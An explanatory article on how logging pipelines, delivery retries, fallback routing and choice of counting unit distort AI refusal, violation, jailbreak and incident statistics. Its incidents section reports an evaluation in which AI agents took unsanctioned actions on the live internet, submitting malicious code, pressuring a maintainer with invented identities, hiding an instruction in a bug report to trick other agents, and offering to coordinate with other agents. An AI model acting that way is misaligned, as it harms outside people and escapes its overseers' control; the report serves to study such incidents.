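# How Logging and Reporting Pipelines Distort AI Safety Statistics

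## From an event to a published number

AI developers, regulators and independent databases publish counts of safety events. A developer may report how many requests its model refused in a month, how many accounts broke its usage rules, or how often testers succeeded with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Public databases count AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People tend to read these figures as measurements of behaviour. For example, they may conclude from a rising refusal rate that the model has become more cautious or its users more troublesome.

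Published AI safety figures are counts of records. A record is the stored trace of a single event, such as one refused request. One refusal can leave no record, one record, or several, and the published number depends on every program and person that handled the records. Incident databases are compiled from reports that people write and editors merge. Counts of refusals and of policy violations (content or conduct that a monitor or reviewer judges to break the provider's rules) come mainly from software, and most of the terms for what goes wrong come from the engineers who run that software.

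### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains widely used standards and tools for producing it, and the project's *Observability primer* defines the basic terms. A log is a timestamped message from a service. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A span records a single operation, with its timing and descriptive labels, and a trace is the set of spans for one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assign one span to each call that a program makes to a generative model.

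A single product can produce all of these. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents the telemetry that organisations can export from its coding tool, Claude Code. If an administrator turns tracing on, each user prompt opens a root span, with child spans for calls to the model and to tools. The same prompt also produces log records and increments several counters.

For counting events, the difference between a log and a metric matters most. A log can hold one record per event, complete with identifiers. A metric arrives already added up, and individual events can't be recovered from the total. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model* explains that the volume of observations makes it infeasible to send each one to the store. Claude Code attaches an identifier for the user's prompt to its log events but never to its metrics, because each prompt would create a new series and the number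 of series would grow without limit. If one refusal increased a counter twice, the total would be one too high, and nobody could detect the error from the total alone. However, a cumulative counter reports its running total every time, so if one reading is lost, the next still includes the events it covered.

### The path of one refused request

Suppose a user asks a Claude model for something that resembles exploit development, and a safety classifier attached to the model declines the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer's software then receives a response with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and the word "refusal" in the field that explains why the answer stopped. A team that looks for problems by counting error codes will therefore miss these refusals. A model can also decline in its own words, in which case someone has to read or classify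 the text to count the refusal.

The decision itself can be misleading. Claude Code can use another classifier to review commands before running them, and Anthropic warns that a check that fails partway can result in a "block". A partial outage of the classifier can therefore look like a rise in blocked commands.

Next, the program that made the request writes a record. Claude Code logs an event named `api_refusal`, with the time, the model, a request identifier and the attempt number. Unless an administrator has switched on detailed logging, the record omits the policy area behind the refusal and keeps only a yes-or-no field for whether the response named one of four areas. The interface has a fifth area, `general_harms`, so a refusal in that area looks the same in the log as a refusal with no category.

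One turn of a conversation can also produce more than one record. Some services automatically re-run a refused request on another model, called a fallback, so that the user gets an answer. If the fallback model also refuses, Claude Code can emit two refusal records for the same turn. Whole types of record can disappear too. Anthropic phased out `safety_event`, a log of permission and safety checks, over versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.312 of Claude Code. A chart based on that event would fall to zero as users upgraded, even if the tool kept blocking commands.

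The record goes from the program to a collector, which gathers telemetry from many sources and forwards it. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes a design in which receivers take the data in, processors work on it and exporters send it out. A processor can remove labels from a record, or drop the record under a filter or sampling rule. Every exporter gets its own copy, which is useful for sending data to different places but causes double counting if two copies end up in the same table.

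A queue may sit between the collector and the store, holding records until the next program is ready for them. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* recommends a dedicated queue, such as the open-source system Kafka, for data that operators must not lose. If the program reading from the queue goes down, records accumulate there for as long as the queue is set to keep them.

The record then enters the store, a queryable database. A counting job, often a scheduled query, selects and counts a given day's refusals and may divide the total by the number of requests. Whoever wrote the job decided which rows qualify, whose clock determines the day, and whether two rows with the same identifier count once or twice. Finally, somebody rounds the result, labels it "refusal rate" and publishes it.

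Large pipelines have many more steps than this. At Datadog, which sells monitoring services, data may pass from an intake service through Kafka to a processing service, then through Kafka again to a router. *How we measure data completeness at scale*, by Touffet and Olivier, reports hundreds of distinct paths for metrics alone in a single region.

### Three delivery rules

Whenever one program sends a record to another, the connection can break before an acknowledgement comes back. According to the Apache Kafka documentation, the sender then cannot determine whether the error happened before or after the receiving queue stored the record. Resending the record could duplicate it, but it could be lost if the sender moves on.

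Engineers distinguish three delivery guarantees. Under at-most-once delivery, the sender never repeats a record, so a failure can lose it. Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats the record until it receives an acknowledgement, which can create duplicates. Under exactly-once delivery, no record is lost or duplicated, even if part of the system fails.

The same choice applies to the program that reads from the queue, and Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* describes both options. Suppose a reader takes a batch of 100 refusal records and crashes after counting 60. Under at-most-once delivery, the reader saves its place at the end of the batch before it starts counting, so its replacement starts at record 101 and 40 refusals never enter the total. Under at-least-once delivery, the reader saves its place only after it finishes the batch, so its replacement starts again at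 record 1 and counts 60 refusals a second time.

Kafka follows the at-least-once rule by default. Telemetry senders typically do the same when a connection breaks, and OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, the standard for moving telemetry between programs, accepts the resulting duplicates as "the right tradeoff for telemetry data". That is probably true for someone watching for outages, since one extra copy of an error message does little harm, but in a safety count a duplicated refusal is counted twice.

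An acknowledgement under the OpenTelemetry standard covers only the transfer from one sender to one receiver, and the standard leaves end-to-end delivery out of its scope. A collector can acknowledge a record, hold it in memory and crash before passing it on. The record can then be lost, because the original sender treats it as delivered.

Exactly-once delivery is possible within Kafka. The queue gives each sender an identifier and checks a running number on its messages to detect repeats, and a reader can save its place and its output in a single transaction. Exactly-once delivery to an outside database generally requires that database's support. Kafka's documentation advises people to read the fine print when a vendor claims exactly-once delivery. Even a sound guarantee covers only messages, not the events they record, so if a program emits two refusal records for one turn, both will reach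 the store.

### Coverage and completeness

Coverage and completeness are easily confused percentages that describe how much a count could include. Coverage is the share of all traffic that a monitor examines, while completeness is the share of emitted records that reach the store used for counting.

Touffet and Olivier measure completeness by splitting a pipeline into segments and comparing how many items enter and leave each one. If ten enter and nine leave, the segment is 90% complete. The ratios of consecutive segments multiply, so five segments at 99% each give about 95% overall. Datadog's measurement begins when data enters Datadog, so it excludes anything a customer's own collector dropped earlier.

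High completeness cannot make up for poor coverage. If a monitor examines 40% of conversations and 99% of its records reach the store, its completeness is 99%, but it provides no information about the other 60% of conversations. Completeness is the share of emitted records that reach the store, so events that no program recorded do not lower it either.

Four faults can make the count differ from the actual number of events. Copies occur when a retry or a second route stores the same record more than once. Losses occur when an emitted record never reaches the store. Sampling keeps only a chosen fraction of the records, which makes the count too low if the counting job treats each kept record as a single event. Lateness occurs when a record, or a reviewer's verdict on it, arrives after the count for its day has closed.

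### An invented service

To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 requests in one day, across 200,000 conversations. It refuses 2,000 of the requests, and those refusals occur in 800 conversations. Reviewers eventually confirm 500 policy violations from that day. Another 5,000 requests end in server errors unrelated to safety.

The true refusal rate is therefore 2,000 out of 1,000,000 requests, or 0.200%. If the service reports refusals as successful responses, as Anthropic does, its error dashboard shows the 5,000 server errors but none of the 2,000 refusals.

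### Why a rate can survive a fault that ruins a count

Let *r* be the true refusal rate and *N* the number of requests. Suppose each refused request leaves an average of *a* records in the store, and each non-refused request leaves an average of *b*. In a perfect pipeline, *a* and *b* both equal 1, but duplicate records raise these averages and lost records lower them.

The store then holds *raN* records of refused requests and (1 − *r*)*bN* records of all the others. A counting job that divides the refusal records by the total finds

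observed rate = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

because *N* cancels. When *r* is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to *b*, and the observed rate is about *r* × *a*/*b*. An exact version of the same rule uses odds, the number of refused requests divided by the number of others: the pipeline multiplies the true odds by *a*/*b*, whatever the size of *r*.

The rate therefore depends on how unevenly the fault affects different kinds of records. If the pipeline loses a fifth of every kind of record, *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and the store holds 1,600 refusal records among 800,000. The rate is still 0.200%, but the refusal count is 400 too low.

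Even loss leaves the rate unchanged only if the numerator and denominator come through the same pipeline. Suppose an analyst takes the number of refusals from those damaged logs and the number of requests from a separate counter that lost nothing. The result is 1,600 out of 1,000,000, or 0.160%, which is too low because only the numerator is missing records.

Real logging faults often affect some kinds of requests more than others. A refusal may trigger retries that an ordinary answer does not, or its record may travel by a separate, busier route. The first case below assumes that duplicate records affect refusals more than other requests, and the second assumes that lost records do.

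| Case | *a* | *b* | Refusal records | Other records | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pipeline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.200% |
| Uneven copies | 1.15 | 1.02 | 2,300 | 1,017,960 | about 0.225% |
| Uneven losses | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1,400 | 988,020 | about 0.141% |

The copies make the refusal rate look about 13% higher than it is, and the losses make it look about 29% lower. If the service had the copying fault on Monday and the loss fault on Tuesday, its published rate would fall by about 37% overnight, even though the model refused exactly 2,000 requests each day. Chance would not explain a drop that large. If refusals were independent, a daily count of 2,000 would typically vary by around 45, or 2%. The count would vary more if refusals clustered in a few conversations, but still by far less than 37%.

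The loss case would also pass a casual check, because the store holds 989,420 of the million records it should have, an overall completeness of 98.9%. Refusals make up so little of the traffic that losing 30% of their records barely changes the total. If every refusal record were lost, overall completeness would still be 98.8%. A safety count therefore needs a completeness figure measured on the refusal records themselves, since the figure for all traffic is weak evidence about a rare event.

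Averages can also hide faults that cancel out. If the pipeline loses a fifth of the refusals and stores the rest an average of 1.25 times each, *a* comes to 1 and the total is right by accident. The individual records are still wrong, and so is anything an analyst works out from them, such as the number of users who received a refusal.

An analyst needs only the ratio *a*/*b* to correct a rate, but needs *a* itself to correct a count. The analyst can't work out either value from the published 0.141%, because a perfect pipeline at a service that had refused only 1,414 requests would report the same figure.

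## Deciding what counts as one refusal, violation, jailbreak or incident

The averages *a* and *b* in that formula cannot be calculated until somebody decides what counts as one refusal. Suppose the store holds eight refusal records from a single conversation in which the service refused eight requests. If each refused request counts as one refusal, *a* is 1 and the pipeline is working correctly. If the whole conversation counts as one refusal, *a* is 8, and an engineer might mistake seven of the records for duplicates and delete them. The count of conversations would then be correct, but the count of refused requests would be too low.

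The software rarely determines what counts as one event. A job that counts refusals on Anthropic's API can record eight, one or none for the same conversation, depending on which field it reads and which options the customer has turned on.

### Three forms of refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal. When a safety classifier intervenes, the field described earlier, which Anthropic calls the stop reason, is set to `refusal`. When a request fails an input or copyright check, the API returns an HTTP 400 error. When the model itself declines, its refusal is ordinary text in the same format as any other answer.

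A counting job can find the stop reason with an exact match. The 400 errors are harder to interpret because they also cover plain mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list many settings that newer models reject with a 400, such as an outdated version of the computer-use tool. Counting every 400 as a refusal would therefore include programming errors, but ignoring them all would miss requests that failed the copyright check. Whoever classifies the refusals in ordinary text has to decide how to count an answer that helps with half of the request.

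The formats have also changed over time. Anthropic introduced the refusal stop reason with the Claude 4 models, so a chart of stop reasons that begins with Claude 3.7 will show refusals first appearing with Claude 4. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published in June, says that the model's own refusals also carry the stop reason `refusal`. Anthropic's current documentation describes them as standard text. If Anthropic changed the format after publishing the guide, counts by stop reason fell without any change in what the models decline. A team can check its own traffic by sending a few prompts that the model itself declines, without the classifier, and reading the responses.

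Some classifier refusals don't concern safety in the usual sense. Anthropic sorts refusals into five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` and a remainder called `general_harms`. The `frontier_llm` category covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. Refusals in `reasoning_extraction` usually come from prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning as part of the answer. The June guide by Bricken and colleagues listed only the cyber, biology and reasoning categories, so a total for all of 2026 may have grown partly because Anthropic added categories. Anthropic acknowledges that even the cyber and biology categories include some harmless work, so a refusal doesn't prove that the user broke a rule.

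Labels other than the HTTP status can also hide a refusal. Anthropic's batch API marks a refused request as `succeeded`, and only the stop reason shows the refusal. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, the value for a normal finish, so Anthropic tells developers to check the `stop_details` field too. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, reports one stop reason for a whole run, taken from the last message. If an agent hits a refusal halfway through a run, recovers and finishes normally, the run-level record does not show the refusal.

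### What a fallback leaves in the response

Fallback, the automatic retry on another model, complicates the count further. A customer of Anthropic switches it on by adding a `fallbacks` parameter to the request. The parameter can name up to three other models, or it can be set to `"default"`, an option that Anthropic added on 24 July 2026 and that picks a model according to the category of the refusal. If the classifier on the requested model declines, the API runs the same request on the next model and returns a single response. Four parts of that response matter for counting:

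- `stop_reason` gives the outcome of the last attempt. If the fallback model answers normally, the value is `end_turn` and the word "refusal" does not appear here.
- `model` contains the name of the model that produced the returned message, which may differ from the one the customer asked for.
- A content block of type `fallback` marks the point where one model gave way to another. Its `from` and `to` fields name the two models, and its `trigger` field holds the category of the refusal, if there was one.
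- `usage.iterations` has one entry for each attempt. A requested model that declined appears as a `message` entry, and the fallback model that answered appears as a `fallback_message` entry.

A `fallback_message` entry can appear even when the user got no answer. If every model in the chain declines, the last attempt still has that label, and the stop reason is `refusal`. Anthropic's sample code therefore checks both fields before it treats a response as answered by a fallback model.

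Load can also change the count. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its rate limit, the API skips the second attempt and returns the original refusal. On a busy day, the number of refusals counted by stop reason can therefore rise even if the classifiers decline no more requests than usual.

After a conversation has fallen back once, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model that answered. This lasts for about an hour and applies only to requests that also include the `fallbacks` parameter. This sticky routing avoids an attempt that would predictably fail. No model declines on such a turn, so the response contains no fallback block. The only traces are the fallback model's name in `model` and a `fallback_message` entry with no `message` entry for the requested model. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so the requested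 model may run again at any time.

Bricken and colleagues recommend `usage.iterations` as the reliable way to check whether a fallback model answered, and warn that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong. Their guide also says that a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, showed no fallback marker if the classifier declined before any output. Anthropic now documents a fallback block as the first item in that case. That change alone could have caused a jump in the count of fallback blocks in streamed traffic.

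Customers can also run the retry in their own software. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a refusal on Amazon Bedrock followed by a separate request to another model. The refusal then keeps its stop reason, but the retry adds a request to the denominator of the refusal rate.

### One conversation of ten turns

If a user sends ten messages to Claude Fable 5 and the classifier declines the third, the application may never remove that message from the conversation. Because the application sends the whole history with every request, the declined message is then present from turn 3 to turn 10. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals".

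The counts below assume that the application sends one request per turn, that nothing else in the conversation triggers the classifier, and that the classifier declines every request it checks that contains the third message. With fallback on, they also assume that the fallback model is always available and always answers. In the middle column, sticky routing never takes effect, for example because the user waits more than an hour between turns. In the last column, it works every time.

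| What the analyst counts | No fallback | Fallback without sticky routing | Fallback with sticky routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with stop reason `refusal` | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses with a new fallback block | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Responses with a `fallback_message` entry | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Times a classifier declined | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| HTTP errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns that left the user without an answer | 8 | 0 | 0 |
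| Conversations with at least one decline | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the user typed the same ten messages and the same classifier judged them. An error-rate dashboard shows no errors in any column. The number of affected conversations is the only non-zero count that stays the same across columns, and only if the counting job checks for fallback blocks as well as stop reasons. A job that checked only stop reasons would find no refused conversations in the last two columns.

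The figures change again when the customer's own software handles retries. If the software tries Fable 5 first on every turn, the conversation takes 18 requests, of which 8 (44%) are refusals. If it stays with the fallback model after turn 3, the conversation takes 11 requests, of which 1 (9%) is a refusal.

Fallback blocks can also be counted more than once, because Anthropic tells customers to send them back as part of the history. If a team logs each request with its response and counts every fallback block, then without sticky routing the log for turn 3 contains one block, turn 4 contains two, and turn 10 contains eight, for a total of 36 blocks from 8 declines. Counting only the blocks in new responses avoids this.

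In the invented service from the previous section, 2,000 refusals occurred in 800 conversations. Suppose every repeat refusal came from an earlier message that nobody had removed, and all customers then switched on fallback with perfect sticky routing. The number of times a classifier declined would fall from 2,000 to 800, or from 0.200% to 0.080% of requests. A count of refusals by stop reason would fall to zero. The share of conversations affected would stay at 0.4% (800 out of 200,000). The 60% fall in classifier refusals, caused only by a change of settings, is larger than the effect of either pipeline fault in the earlier example.

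Counting by conversation also affects the rate, because longer conversations have more chances to trigger a classifier. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a refusal, about 4.9% of 50-request conversations would contain one, compared with 0.1% of single-request conversations. *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, a trade brief from Tech Jack Solutions, reports that Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate per request could be far lower, and the session rate could rise just because people held longer sessions.

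Which count to use depends on the purpose. Someone studying the classifier needs the number of times it declined divided by the number of requests it examined, which excludes turns that sticky routing sent elsewhere. A product team measuring how often users go without an answer can use the stop reason. The number of affected conversations is the safest of the three for comparisons before and after a change in fallback settings. Anthropic advises developers to record one event for each refusal and another for each response that a fallback model served, and to monitor the difference between the two totals. In the sticky-routing column that difference is seven, even though every turn received an answer, so an alert based on it would also need to recognise sticky turns.

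### The same outcome under other labels

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, `cyber_policy`, that the company returns for some blocked requests. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can receive it for a single suspicious request. Other customers receive it after their suspicious activity has crossed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked their access to the model. During that time, even harmless requests to that model fail with the same code. A thousand such errors could therefore mean a thousand suspicious requests or one blocked customer whose program kept retrying. The error can also arrive partway through a streamed response, when the server has normally already sent a success code.

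According to OpenAI's documentation, a response from its interface can also be incomplete with the reason `content_filter`, and a message can contain a refusal part instead of text. A team that counts only `cyber_policy` errors will miss both.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI models on Azure, distinguishes between blocked prompts and blocked output. A blocked prompt returns a 400 error with the code `content_filter`. Blocked output returns a 200 with `content_filter` as its finish reason, Microsoft's equivalent of a stop reason. A customer can ask for several answers in one call, and the filter may withhold only one of them, so the analyst must choose whether to count calls or answers. If the filter goes down, the request goes through unfiltered with an error note. An outage therefore lowers Microsoft's count of blocked content, whereas a failed check in Claude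 Code can raise the number of blocked commands.

Evaluation tools add their own labels. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), translates Anthropic's `refusal` into `content_filter`, according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. Searching merged Inspect and Azure logs for `content_filter` would therefore return a mix of refused requests, blocked prompts and single withheld answers.

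Inspect's fallback count is the number of requests that a fallback model served, including those sent by sticky routing. For the ten-turn conversation, the count would be 8 in both fallback columns. The documentation includes a sample scanner that attaches the words "refused this request" to every generation with a fallback record. With sticky routing, seven of the scanner's eight results would describe refusals that never happened. An analyst can tell these seven from the real refusal because AISI records sticky turns with an empty list of handoffs.

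Refusals can also distort test scores. By default, Inspect sends a refused sample on to scoring, where it typically gets zero, just like a sample in which the model tried and failed. In a hacking test, a cautious classifier can therefore make a model look less skilled than it is. The `fail_on_refusal` option turns refusals into visible errors. If an agent is allowed three retries, a single step can produce four refusals before the sample fails.

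The Next Web reports that OpenAI publishes an internal measure of how often a model completes requests in categories such as exploit-chain development, and the outlet presents it as a refusal rate. But a model can also fail to complete a request because it runs out of output length or gets stuck. Unless OpenAI excludes those cases, subtracting the completion rate from 100% gives only an upper limit on the refusal rate.

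### Policy violations: messages, conversations or accounts

A count of violating messages measures volume, so a few heavy users can dominate it. Suppose that the 500 confirmed violations at the invented service were all messages, and that one automated account sent 300 of them while 100 other accounts sent two each. If the service bans the automated account and the others carry on as before, the next day's message count drops by 60%, from 500 to 200, while the number of violating accounts drops by 1%, from 101 to 100. Both figures are correct, but a headline saying violations fell by 60% would mislead most readers about how many people were breaking the rules.

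Counting conversations makes sense for violations that no single message contains. A user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps, and a reviewer may recognise the purpose only after reading all of them. If the reviewer has to count messages instead, it is unclear whether to mark the last message, every message or none.

Counting accounts comes closest to counting people, but providers define accounts differently. OpenAI classifies individual requests by risk, then acts against organisations or end users. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets a warning and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can attach a `safety_identifier` to each end user, which lets OpenAI block that person alone. The identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so one person could be counted as two if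 a developer doesn't pass the same value to each.

Anthropic made a similar change in October 2026. According to Anthropic, platforms and resellers can now use "user profiles" to show which of their customers each request is for, so that a restriction or ban can apply to one customer instead of the whole organisation. If three of a reseller's customers broke the rules, Anthropic might previously have recorded one banned organisation. With profiles, it could record three banned customers and no banned organisation. Anyone charting "banned accounts" across that date would need to state which of these they counted.

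A count depends on the stage of the process as well as the unit. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about an additional check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. The check may only delay the answer. Requests flagged by a classifier, violations confirmed by a reviewer and accounts banned by the provider are therefore separate statistics, even when each is reported as a number of people.

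### Jailbreaks: attempts, successes or methods

A jailbreak attempt can be counted by judging the input alone, but counting successes requires judging the model's output. Microsoft offers an optional classifier for "user prompt attacks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The number of prompts it flags is a count of attempts and a poor guide to successes, because a flagged attack may fail. The count may also miss the most effective attacks, since a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards can get past the classifier too.

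Test results are easier to count because the tester knows how many attempts there were, but the choice of unit still changes the answer. Suppose a tester tries four jailbreak methods on 50 forbidden questions, with five tries for each combination, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If 30 attempts succeed, all with the same method and spread over 10 of the questions, then 3% of attempts succeeded, but the tester got answers to 20% of the questions, and 25% of the methods worked at least once.

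The 3% is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The tester could lower it to 1.5% by adding 1,000 attempts with methods that never work, but the one effective method would be just as dangerous. Counting distinct methods avoids this problem but requires a rule for when two prompts use the same method. If a tester counts each rewording as a new method, the number of methods can grow almost as fast as the number of attempts.

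Fallback can obscure which system an attacker has beaten. Suppose a tester sends a forbidden question to Fable 5, its classifier declines, and Claude Opus 4.8 gives a harmful answer. The service has failed, but an analyst who files the result under the requested model will wrongly record a successful attack on Fable 5. The full chain is the right unit for claims about the product. To make a claim about one model, the analyst should use `usage.iterations` to find the model that answered, or switch fallback off during the test.

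### Incidents: actions, runs or affected people

In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of AI agents by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two such networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 of these actions in total. In the episode that AISI considers most serious, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

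AISI attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other 2 to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run used one model, nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
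| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

The overall 8.2% depends heavily on the mix of models. If AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many runs, the overall share would probably have been higher without any model behaving differently. The share for each model is more informative, although one run out of 35 is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Actions are the least stable of these units because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. In *Incident Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces AISI's diagram of the most serious run. It shows a malicious code submission, an instruction hidden in a bug report to trick other AI agents, emails to both of the project's maintainers, five file transfers and a fake message from a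 bot. Counting each email and transfer separately gives at least ten actions in that run alone.

The accounts also use the word "incident" differently. Willison applies it to the individual actions, writing that most of "the reported incidents" involved Mythos 5. AISI declared one security incident in July, and in October its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) still referred to a single incident. A database could therefore record 1, 10 or 19 incidents from the same disclosure, even before handling press reports that describe the same event. Anthropic has reported four incidents in seven runs, so its figures can't be added to AISI's without a common unit. The count also depends on how a database treats harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so a database that requires actual harm would record zero incidents, while one that includes near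 misses would record at least one.

Counting affected people comes closest to measuring the harm that incident statistics are supposed to track. In the run that Willison shows, they include the two maintainers and an outside user who tested the suspicious code. AISI also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the model had interacted with, and contacted other affected parties. A count of victims can describe the scale of an event but can't easily become a rate, because the denominator, the number of people an agent could have reached from the open internet, has no clear limit.

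The total number of runs is known, which makes runs the best unit for comparing models in a test, but in this case they were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the ten runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did. A standard margin of error treats each run as a separate trial, so it would make the 20.9% for Mythos 5 look more precise than it is.

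## Removing duplicate records without removing real events

Once a team has decided what counts as one event, it should remove copies, meaning any further records of the same event, before counting. But records of two real events can look exactly alike. Hundreds of people may send the same jailbreak prompt on the same afternoon, and some may send it twice. A broader rule for identifying copies removes more of them but is also more likely to delete real events, and the right rule depends on where the copies come from.

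### Re-sending after a lost acknowledgement

Under at-least-once delivery, a sender resends the whole batch if the acknowledgement is lost, so the store can end up with two copies of every record. OpenTelemetry senders are also supposed to retry after several error codes, including 504, which means that an intermediate server stopped waiting for a response. The store behind that server may already have written the batch.

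The average number of copies follows from the chance of losing an acknowledgement. Suppose every batch reaches the store, the network loses each acknowledgement with probability *q*, and the sender keeps trying until one arrives. Let *M* be the mean number of times the store writes each record. The first attempt writes it once. With probability *q* the acknowledgement disappears and the sender is back where it started, with another *M* writes to come on average. Therefore

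*M* = 1 + *qM*, so *M* = 1/(1 − *q*)

Attempts that never reach the store do not change this result, because they leave no record. The store holds 1.01 records per event if *q* is 1%, 1.11 if it is 10%, and 2 if it is 50%. In the earlier example of uneven copies, refusals left 1.15 records each and other requests left 1.02, which would happen if the route for refusals lost 13% of its acknowledgements and the other route lost 2%. A sender that gives up after *m* attempts leaves (1 − *q*^*m*)/(1 − *q*) records on average.

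In practice *q* is rarely constant, and copies cluster in the hours when something is wrong. Suppose *q* is 0.1% for 23 hours of the day and 90% for one bad hour. If refusals arrive evenly, the bad hour has ten times as many records as usual, and the day averages 1.38 records per refusal. An analyst who put the day's average *q* of 3.8% into the formula would expect only 1.04. Analysts should therefore measure copies hour by hour.

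The formula also assumes that each loss is independent, but a failing connection tends to keep failing. OpenTelemetry recommends exponential backoff, in which the sender waits longer after each failure. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, a record first sent at the start of a ten-minute fault that destroys every acknowledgement will be sent ten times during the fault and once afterwards. A twenty-minute fault would add only one more copy. A store that is completely down writes none of these copies. Duplicates are worst when the store is overloaded but still writing.

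Repeating a cumulative counter reading does no harm, since the second reading gives the same total. A delta reading gives only the change since the last one, so a job that doesn't check for duplicates adds that change to the count every time it processes the reading. OpenTelemetry puts a start and end time on delta readings, so a job can detect two that cover the same period.

### Webhook redelivery

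A webhook is a message that a service sends to a customer's server when something happens. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions properly and can send a webhook called `safety.alert.created` when it finds a possible problem. OpenAI suggests that organisations use these webhooks to track such events centrally, so a webhook delivered more than once can inflate a safety count.

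If the customer's server doesn't return a success code within a few seconds, OpenAI keeps resending the webhook for up to 72 hours. Suppose the server adds one to its alert count, then spends ten seconds looking up the affected request before replying. By then OpenAI has treated the delivery as a failure, so it sends the alert again and the server counts it again. OpenAI advises customers to reply first and do slow work afterwards, but it warns that faults in its own systems can also occasionally produce duplicates.

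Each copy of a repeated message has the same `webhook-id`, which OpenAI recommends using as an idempotency key, an identifier for recognizing repeats. The customer stores the key of each message it counts and ignores any later message with the same key. Each alert also has its own identifier, which the customer can use to look up the identifier of the request that triggered it. Two alerts about the same request add two to a count of alerts but only one to a count of requests.

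Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks* covers notifications of changes in hosted agent sessions, such as an agent starting or stopping. Anthropic tries to deliver each event up to three times, using the same `event.id` but a new `webhook-timestamp` each time. A team that built its deduplication key from the whole message, including the headers, would count each retry as a new event.

### Several recordings of one model call

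Some duplicates are created before any data is sent over the network. Microsoft warns that if developers turn on telemetry for both an agent and the chat client inside it, the spans from both will contain the same prompts and responses. A monitor that scans the text of every span could then flag one prompt twice. Microsoft suggests turning on telemetry for only one of the two.

Braintrust's *PydanticAI integration counts wrapper spans as LLM calls* describes a similar problem with PydanticAI, a toolkit for building agents. PydanticAI creates nested spans for streaming, running the agent, handling fallback and making the actual call, and labels them all as model calls. Braintrust, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, suggests counting only spans whose names begin with patterns such as `chat gpt` or `chat claude`. If a team later adopts a model whose name is not on the list, the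 count will omit that model's calls.

These spans have different identifiers, so a check for repeated identifiers won't catch them. Langfuse, another monitoring service, suggests instead using the instrumentation scope, a label that shows which library created a span. A team can keep the spans from one library and drop the rest. But if it drops a parent span, Langfuse shows the children as separate top-level traces, so the count of top-level traces can rise after the clean-up.

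Overlapping counter readings can also come from separate servers counting different events. OpenTelemetry requires each stream of metric readings to have a single writer and directs receivers to remove any overlap. Suppose two servers mistakenly report their refusals under one name, with running totals of 500 and 300. The store receives 500, 300, 500, 300. A job that treats each drop as a restart adds 300 at the drop and 200 at the next rise, so the total grows by 500 per cycle even with no new refusals. Discarding one server's readings would stop the growth but also delete real refusals, so it is better to give the servers different names.

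### Replays, resumed sessions and forks

After an outage, engineers often replay records from a saved queue, starting before the outage began and ending after service returned so that they don't miss any. If the invented service had an outage from 14:00 to 15:00 and its engineers replayed everything from 13:00 to 16:00, records from the two healthy hours would enter the store twice. With 2,000 refusals spread evenly over the day, that would add about 167 duplicate refusals. The engineers can avoid this by clearing those three hours from the table first, or by writing each record under its original key so that it replaces the earlier row.

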